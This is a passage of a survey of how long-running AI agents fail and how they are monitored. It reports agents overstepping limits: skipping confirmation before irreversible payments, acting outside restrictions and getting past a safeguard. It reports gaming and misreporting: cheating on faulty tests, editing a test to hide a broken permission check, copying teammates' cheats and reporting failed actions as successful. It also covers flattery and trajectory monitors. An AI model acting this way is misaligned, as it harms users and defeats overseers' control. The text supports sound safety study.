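In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries during training, according to *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026).

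### Notes files

A compaction summary normally serves one session, but a notes file can affect an agent's work for months. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that explored a simulated island and wrote down what they learned. After 30 hours, some of them did worse on one-hour building tasks than agents with no notes. The researchers suspect that these agents had written down false beliefs. One had recorded that tower blocks must be thrown rather than placed. When the researchers removed every mention of a technique from an agent's notes, the agent's abilities changed, although the model's weights did not.

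In these cases the notes were wrong. Notes can also cause harm when the user's request was reasonable and the agent carried it out correctly.

### The Memory Trap

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with one of six variants of "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. Each model was tested on all 120 combinations of chore and reply.

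A user waived confirmation for one set of files. After one deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model judge compared 599 notes from five Claude models with the instructions they were based on, and rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average on a five-level scale. The scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others.

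The researchers then started a fresh session, loaded a note and gave the agent a simulated task with higher stakes. A judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9. Half of the 300 new tasks involved coding, and the rest involved areas of everyday life such as housing, education and immigration. In 200 tasks, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would reveal the problem. The agent had system instructions to be careful with irreversible actions. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent acted without asking or checking.

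Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the set of tasks. All the notes came from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. They also made agents skip safety checks that would not have interrupted anyone.

In one case close to the invoice agent's work, a user asks the agent to apply a month-end payment configuration. When the agent opens it, it can see that about $1.2 million in supplier payments will go to an unverified external account. Sonnet 4.6 questioned this in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten runs when it had its note about confirmation.

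Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. Let H be the earlier session, m the memory of it, sc(H) the situations in which the lesson from H is justified, and sc(m) the situations that m covers as written. A note is too broad if

sc(m) \ sc(H) ≠ ∅

meaning that it covers at least one situation outside sc(H). Suppose that acting without asking is right only in context c₀. If the note keeps this condition and the agent follows it exactly, it does no harm. If the note says only "act without asking", the agent does harm in every other context, so the rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the new situation x isn't c₀.

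Overly broad notes explain only part of the result. A raw transcript records exactly what happened, so its scope matches that of the session, but transcripts raised unsafe actions too. These are the averages for the 200 tasks in which the agent should have asked the user:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
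| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The agents evidently also applied accurate memories too broadly. Even notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. A person who checked the notes by reading them could easily approve a dangerous one.

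Liang and colleagues had some agents spend ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests, then gave them coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass only by cheating. Notes from those sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Newer models did better on these tasks, but not on all the others in the study. In another experiment, a correct test had detected a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. Sonnet 5 hid the defect by changing the test in 82% of runs with notes and 3% without.

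Notes about a user's feelings also affected judgement. When Sonnet 4.6's notes described distressed users who had asked for kindness, the model preferred the user's poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Notes about users who wanted stricter feedback led Opus 4.7 to claim flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

The researchers designed these tasks to provoke the failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in practice. The agents' memory also held very little besides the note. When the memory file already held about 2,300 characters on topics such as the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate fell from 80% to 53%, as fewer of its notes stated a standing rule. Three of the other Claude models showed no comparable drop.

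A single-call test can't reveal this failure, because it takes two sessions to produce. Sonnet 4.6 looks almost perfectly safe in the version without memory, which is the study's closest equivalent to a bare-model test. The earlier session also looks harmless, since the agent just does a small favour the user asks for. A tester could paste a note into a single prompt, but would first have to find out what kind of note the model writes after ordinary work.

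### Searchable stores and facts that change

The harness can also keep an agent's records in a database and, for each run, load only those that seem relevant to the current input. A common method compares numerical representations of the input's meaning and each record's. This finds records about the right subject but doesn't show which are current. A search for supplier 1207's prices could return both last year's list and this year's.

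Mishra and Mishra tested several forms of memory on tasks where a fact had changed between sessions. The ranges below cover the three fields, and the costs come from simple customer support sessions.

| Memory | Success after a fact changed | Cost per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full transcript of earlier sessions | 95–100% | $0.00126 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% | $0.00066 |
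| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% | $0.00095 |
| Fact store combined with search | 50–80% | $0.00111 |
| Search over past records | 35–70% | $0.00073 |

The full transcript did well because it shows the order of events, but it cost the most. Adding search to the fact store made results worse because the search returned values that the store had already replaced. The agent used the correct value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the search returned it, and in some of the others it may have picked an older value. Each range comes from few tasks. In a larger experiment with three models, success with search alone ranged from 30% to 95%, so chance and the choice of model both matter a lot.

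Companies can't assume that a memory product replaces old facts. *StaleBench* (2026) tested two releases of one product and found that the newer one didn't replace them by default. A simple add-on that contains no model raised the two releases' scores by 18.0 and 36.7 points.

Overwriting can also discard information that is still needed. In *AMBER* (2026), when web agents rewrote their memory at each step, only 7.5% of runs still had the error message in memory after three steps. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory. An accountant may also need last month's price, which an overwritten store no longer contains. *MoM* (2026) proposes keeping one current value for each fact, with the earlier values and their sources stored behind it.

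Memory can even make an agent perform worse than it would with none. *Experience Rot* (2026) examined agents that had learned to use an online service, which then changed without notice. When the documentation was incomplete, these agents did worse than agents with no experience. Their past success had led them to stop checking, so they reported failed actions as successful. The services were small and synthetic, with one change at a time, but the software agents use in practice also changes. If the packaging company's bank changed the meaning of a field in its payment form, an agent with a year of successful payments might be slower to notice than a new one.

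### Shared files

Several agents can also use the same files. Suppose the company's purchasing agent writes in a shared file that it has accepted supplier 1207's new prices, when it has only received them. The invoice agent reads the entry and pays the higher amount. The record of that payment then seems to confirm the new prices, so a third agent that checks the file finds two entries that agree.

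Sharing might also correct errors. The agents on the simulated island mostly held different false beliefs, so the researchers suggest that comparing notes could help them find their mistakes. This is only a proposal so far, and it would help less if all the agents ran the same model and tended to make the same mistake.

### What the research neglects

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep state between tasks, whether or not the agents run continuously. Of these, 269 cover retrieving stored information and 200 cover writing it, but only 66 cover forgetting and 27 cover rollback, which means undoing bad state and the decisions based on it. None reports how often an agent recovers after its memory is corrupted, or what resources recovery takes.

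The corpus is incomplete, and deciding what a work covers takes some judgement. But the researchers searched specifically for work on permissions, deletion and rollback, so they probably haven't exaggerated the gap. The gap seems to be narrowing, since the share of works that cover forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Ding and colleagues recommend asking six questions about any stored item: what authorises it to influence an action, which users and tasks it applies to, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it is evidence or a command. Sonnet 4.6's note about confirmation leaves most of these questions unanswered. Authority is the least studied of the six, with 72 works.

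### Remedies

Storing a user's rules separately can protect them from compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the harness then added to each summary. The list kept 90–95% of the rules. Compliance on two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%, rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The bookkeeper's rule would probably have survived this way. But keeping a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys it, as the 13 sessions with deletions after a repeated instruction show.

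Recording where each note came from helps with corrections. If someone corrects a fact but leaves a conclusion that the agent drew from it, the conclusion can still mislead later runs. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), leaving such conclusions in place reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 90.7%. The record needn't be complete. A model that noted only the facts that materially supported each conclusion captured about half of all the links, but these were enough to find 95–100% of the outdated conclusions. *PACMI* (2026), a system that traces and invalidates such conclusions, made 3 errors in 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Its advantage came entirely from questions that assumed something out of date.

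*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) examines notes that accurately cite a record that a newer one has replaced. For example, the invoice agent's note on prices might correctly cite the March price list as its source after the supplier has issued a new list in April. The harness therefore has to check both what the source is and whether it is still valid.

Expiry dates are simpler, but there is less evidence for them. Permission to skip confirmation could expire at the end of the session in which the user gave it, which would have kept it out of the high-stakes tasks in *The Memory Trap*. Liang and colleagues propose storing each memory with its scope, but they didn't test this. A fixed date is a crude solution for facts, because a price may change tomorrow while a supplier's address stays the same for years. In *Experience Rot*, checking whether a remembered method still produced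 the right result worked reliably but required extra model calls. Neither labelling memories with the software version nor pointing the agent to the documentation worked reliably.

Permissions belong outside the agent's notes and summaries. If the company sets payments to "needs approval", the harness stops the €4,180 payment in step 4 whatever the summary contains. Liang and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which the harness asks the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action, but they haven't tested it either. The best evidence for such controls is Cartagena and Teixeira's finding that enforcement outside the model reduced leaks. The agent must also have no way to edit these settings, or it might rewrite them as Audel rewrote its guard.

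## What changes over long runs: feedback, accumulated errors and persistence

An agent's earlier work can reach its later inputs through saved notes or through the outside world. When the packaging company's agent asks a supplier for a discount, the supplier's answer goes into a later context, and the agent's next email depends on it. This is a feedback loop, in which the model's output changes the world and the model adjusts to the result when it arrives as input.

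Suppose the company tells the agent to get lower prices. After some weeks, its notes record that suppliers agree to lower prices more often when an email mentions a cheaper rival. The agent starts mentioning rivals more often, and eventually it mentions one that doesn't exist. Nobody told it to lie, and each email may differ only slightly from the one before.

### In-context reward hacking

Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) were the first to state this problem clearly, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking usually refers to training, when a model learns to score well on a measured goal in a way its developers didn't want. In-context reward hacking is a similar problem that occurs during use, when the model gets better at a goal from one round to the next but causes harmful side effects along the way.

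The paper distinguishes two mechanisms. In output refinement, the model revises an output after seeing how the previous one performed. An agent that posts on Twitter to attract engagement might reread its earlier posts and make the next one more provocative. In experiments with simulated readers, engagement and toxicity rose together. In policy refinement, the model changes its approach after hitting an obstacle. For example, an agent paying an invoice gets an error because the account has insufficient funds, so it transfers money from another account without permission.

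A fixed set of test prompts misses both effects, because the worst contexts may arise only from the model's own outputs. The first post might easily pass a toxicity test, and so might the first payment attempt. Alexander Pan and colleagues recommended running tests for more rounds, simulating more kinds of feedback, and adding unusual events such as tool errors.

### Later experiments with feedback

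In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a different team led by Jane Pan compared a model's scores with human ones. GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds while a second copy of GPT-3.5 graded each version and suggested changes. The grader's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. A third copy, which graded each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, stayed close to the human scores, so the history seems to have inflated the grades. When the editor and grader saw different amounts of history, the gap between the grader and the humans was no longer statistically significant. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Both models are now old and the study used only 23 original essays, but many harnesses still use one copy of a model to check another copy's work.

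Newer models can also follow bad feedback. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. In each round, the model saw one test that its program had failed, either correct or wrong, and revised the program. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with fewer correct programs than they started with. Sonnet got worse from round to round, although it kept improving on the original problems. GPT-5 tended to alternate between breaking its program to satisfy a wrong test and repairing it when shown a correct one.

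Most models erred most often by reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Few of the bad revisions were crude tricks such as writing the expected answer into the code. Reinterpreting the problem isn't obviously dishonest, since a programmer who trusted the tests might do the same, and the models could respond only by changing their code. The experiment is better evidence that feedback can lead a model away from a correct answer than that the model is trying to cheat.

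When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to revise programs after feedback, the number of such errors they identified rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with wrong tests to the training, the number fell to 85. The resulting model did slightly worse on a separate set of ordinary coding problems, perhaps because it had also become slower to accept correct feedback.

*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) found that obstacles can also make agents less likely to follow rules. Agents were given tasks such as planning an urgent trip without flying, in which the only practical solution broke a rule. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o kept fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. It often justified the violations elaborately in its reasoning, and it committed slightly more of them when asked to reflect on its plan first. Jiang and colleagues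 argue that such pressure builds up during a run as resources dwindle. But they created much of it by designing tasks that the agent couldn't complete within the rules, so their results are better evidence about the effects of conflicting demands than about the effects of run length.

### The arithmetic of accumulated error

Even without feedback of this kind, a longer task is more likely to fail because more steps can go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. If p is 99%, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time.

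The number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step.

| Reliability per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Success falls below half at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

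The formula applies to chains of steps that depend on one another, so the total number of calls can be misleading. The inbox agent makes about 4,000 calls a month, but most emails take about five. If each call has a 99% chance of being correct, the agent would handle 95% of emails correctly and get about two wrong each day. The month's calls would form one long chain only if errors carried over from one email to the next, for instance through the agent's notes.

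In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the same model to how long a task takes a person. With a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation METR. They found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are between a sixth and a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. A constant failure rate would make them about a third as long.

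In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since replaced the constant rate with one that falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success curves can't establish a falling rate either. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry 10%. The average risk is 5.5% at the first step. By step 51, nearly all the runs still going are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 1.1%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed. The same curve could even occur if the risk rose as a run went on.

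Zhao then tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which Ord's reading requires. In four experiments with two open-weight models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the input. An agent can therefore be less reliable from the start of a long task, before it has made any mistake.

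### Earlier mistakes in the context

Sinha and colleagues looked for a further effect, in which errors in the history make later errors more likely. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B without reasoning, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

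To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. They then measured its accuracy at turn 100, counting only whether it updated the previous total correctly. With an entirely correct history, small models still did worse than at the start, presumably because the context was long. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in both large and small models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible way to continue a transcript full of them.

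Self-conditioning doesn't change pᵗ if the first error ruins the task. It matters when the task can still succeed after an error, because the agent then continues with that error in its context.

Reasoning removed the effect in this test. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and they didn't refer back to those answers as they reasoned. Dropping older turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason, but a harness can do this only if the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped some at first but used up the context window sooner.

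With reasoning, GPT-5 could also add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% reliability per step. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than office work. In sets of failed runs from three more realistic benchmarks, Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning. Those figures are rough because they count cases where an agent kept repeating a mistake, which can have other causes.

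### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The simple formula underestimates success when agents can fix their errors. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

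Models can correct their mistakes more easily when they have outside evidence, such as an error message or a failed test. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models don't reliably improve their reasoning using only their own judgement, and sometimes make it worse. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that compared possible sequences of steps in advance often did.

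Agents may not correct an error even when they have evidence against it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors entered in about the first 18% of the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. The new plan typically kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the trouble returned in another form.

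In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These findings can't show how often agents catch their mistakes and finish the job, because the researchers studied only runs that failed. Claude also annotated the runs, and no human checked even a subset of the annotations. Still, the results suggest that restarting an agent from a backup often won't help. In 56 of the runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, and restoring the agent's earlier state would have repeated it.

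### OpenAI's long-running model

An agent that doesn't give up can repair more of its mistakes, but it can also keep working against a restriction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described this in a model that the company used internally and had designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use, staff observed behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed.

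In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and acted outside its restrictions to do so. Earlier models had given up on the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. No attacker was involved, but as in a prompt injection, the agent followed text it read while working instead of the instructions it had been given.

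In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A safeguard blocked the attempt, and the model then acted outside its restrictions again. It stated that it was doing so, both to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents. Improvements on these tests, it reports, led to safer behaviour in actual use.
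- It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and training for this kept the model within its instructions for longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
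- It gave users a better view of long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

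The company restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since and was adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. It didn't publish how often the model had misbehaved before or after the changes, or how many sessions it had monitored, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

### Single actions and whole trajectories

OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately wasn't enough for this model. The simulated bank agent that sent $1,000 twice to get around a transfer limit showed the same weakness of separate checks in two steps. A harmful pattern can be harder to see when it is spread over hundreds of steps. Suppose the invoice agent corrects a supplier's contact details in the morning, updates the bank account on file at noon and pays an invoice in the evening. The company allows each of these actions, but if one email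 from a stranger prompted all three, their combined effect is to send the company's money to a thief.

A single-action check computes a verdict from aₜ, perhaps with the current permissions. A trajectory check uses everything so far, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ, and can assess what the sequence is leading to. It takes more compute because the monitor has to read a growing history, which may outgrow its context window. It can also come too late to stop an action. In the example, the pattern becomes clear only at the payment, so the harness still has to hold the payment until the check is complete. Single-action checks are still better for actions that are unacceptable in any context.

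### Does monitoring fix the model?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid report, but argued that the remedies missed the main problem, which was that the model would break its restrictions to complete a task even when the user obviously didn't want this. Mowshowitz wrote that better memory for instructions might help somewhat, but that the model hadn't simply forgotten them. Monitoring catches attempts without changing what leads the model to make them, and a more capable model may find ways around the monitor. The report also didn't explain why the earlier safeguards had detected the behaviour only after it happened.

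OpenAI's account offers a partial answer, since the company did train the model to take fewer unwanted actions and gave memory for instructions only as an example. Forgetting does cause violations in long runs, as the rules lost in compaction show. A limited deployment with a working monitor is also a reasonable way to discover failures nobody anticipated. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called for careful measurement and monitoring instead of alarm or complacency.

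Mowshowitz's explanation of the behaviour's cause is stronger, though. The model's own statements show that, at least once, it knew about the restriction it was working around. The replay mainly tested whether the safeguards caught unwanted actions, and OpenAI didn't report how often the retrained model still attempted them. If the attempts have become rare, the monitor is a backup. If they are still common, safety depends on the monitor, and a persistent model can make many attempts, each of which adds to the chance that one will get through.

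### When one agent's output is another's input

In a team of agents, feedback can come from another agent's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

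When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could open a file of code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled an entry accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast probably overstates the influence of teammates. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, in which case both an agent and its teammates would cheat more often. The teams' instructions also contained a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 44% cheated with no teammate's work in view. A fairer comparison comes from an experiment in which Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the file contained:

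| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

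Agents might copy a teammate's cheat because it seems permitted or because it shows them how to pass. The results support both explanations. When agents could read in the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, which suggests that approval matters, but 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway, so rejecting bad work doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

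The cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, where the file was empty. Among agents that had seen none, 32% did. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on keeping the earlier conversation in the context.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

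Warnings worked best before the system had approved a cheat. After an honest agent used the team's chat to point out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but nobody has tested that here. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

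Less controlled cases show a similar pattern. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, including fraudulent ones, so agents that searched the library for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs too. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines a separate incident in which agents found exploits that others had posted on a message board. The foundation cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much the other agents influenced them.

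## Do bare-model safety scores predict agent behaviour?

The packaging company has to choose a model before it can see how an agent handles its inbox. It can read published safety scores, but many come from tests of the bare model. Researchers disagree about how well these scores predict an agent's behaviour, partly because their studies have measured different things.

### Scaffold-generalization and construct validity

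*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests in which a model reads a description of a situation and says what it would do or which action is right. For example, in TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model has to imagine that it is a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and entertained and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Researchers often present the combined answers as a measure of a broad property such as safety or trustworthiness.

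This interpretation depends on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization, the assumption that a model's answers about described situations carry over to its behaviour in real ones when it runs in a harness. It also depends on situation-generalization, the assumption that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to others. Nearly every safety test relies on situation-generalization, even a test of a complete agent, but only tests that leave out the harness also rely on scaffold-generalization.

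A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and consistent scores alone do not show this. For example, a questionnaire about extraversion is valid only if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way, and psychologists have to observe people to find out. The equivalent check for a safety questionnaire is to compare models' answers with what agents built on those models do.

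### Four differences

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answering a question about a situation differs from acting in it in four ways:

- The inputs are different. A questionnaire might tell the model that it works inside an AI company, that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then ask whether it would. An agent in that situation would receive a jumble of workplace text, with colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade. Nothing in it would mention copying, and the agent would have to work out that the upgrade meant its own replacement.
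- The outputs are different. A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made actions. An agent builds its actions from small steps, which may all look harmless individually.
- An agent interacts with its surroundings, so the results of one step affect the next. A questionnaire usually ends after one reply.
- The processing before the output is different, because a harness can prompt the model to plan, reason at length and consult stored notes.

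A questionnaire could still work if models could predict their own behaviour and reported their predictions honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that they can. The text a model first learns from contains no examples of its own behaviour, since people wrote it before the model existed, and later training does little to teach it to predict itself. There is some evidence against this view, since models trained to write insecure code can describe this tendency without being trained to describe it. But it is much harder for a model to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar harness from a three-sentence description.

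These differences could make scaffold-generalization fail, but whether they do is an open empirical question, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept. Some of their evidence is only indirectly relevant. For instance, they cite a study in which access to tools greatly improved a model's accuracy on questions about dates, which is a change in ability, not safety. They also cite a more directly relevant experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misaligned model standard training on human feedback. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks, so its chat score would have been a misleading guide to its behaviour as an agent.

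They still see a use for questionnaires in assessing narrow risks from chatbots. For agents, they suggest checking the questionnaire first, by training a model to have a known bad tendency and seeing whether the questionnaire detects it. If it doesn't, a good score on that questionnaire is no reassurance.

### What counts as predicting

A bare-model score can be useful even if it doesn't match the agent's score. Let b(m) be model m's failure rate in a bare-model test, and a(m, h) the failure rate of an agent that runs m in harness h. The test predicts the level if

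a(m, h) ≈ b(m)

and it predicts the ranking if, for any two models m and m′,

b(m) < b(m′) implies a(m, h) < a(m′, h).

If agents always failed twice as often as the bare models did, bare-model scores would rank the models correctly but understate how often the agents fail. The ranking is enough for a company that has already decided to use an agent and only has to pick a model, but a company deciding whether to let an agent pay invoices at all needs to know the agent's actual failure rate.

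### Safety Under Scaffolding

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest controlled comparison. It tested the February 2026 versions of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A sycophancy benchmark tests whether the model agrees with the user's opinions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether it refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that sound harmful.

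Each model answered the same questions through a direct API call and in three harnesses:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question.
- The multi-agent harness has a second call to the same model criticise the answer, after which the first can revise it once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into smaller ones, has separate "worker" calls answer them, and uses a final call to combine the results.

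After exclusions there were 60,112 scored evaluations. The table shows the percentage of answers that counted as safe or correct:

| | All four benchmarks | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct API | 75.9% | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| ReAct | 75.1% | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | 64.2% | 34.2% |

Gringras decided in advance to treat an average difference of less than 2 points as negligible. ReAct and the multi-agent harness both met this standard, scoring 0.8 points below the direct API. This is better evidence of similarity than simply not finding a significant difference, which can happen because a study is too small. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

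For two of the harnesses, the bare-model score predicted the average level very well. This is less surprising for ReAct, because that harness called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with the relevant records. The other three quarters of those runs were single calls with a longer prompt.

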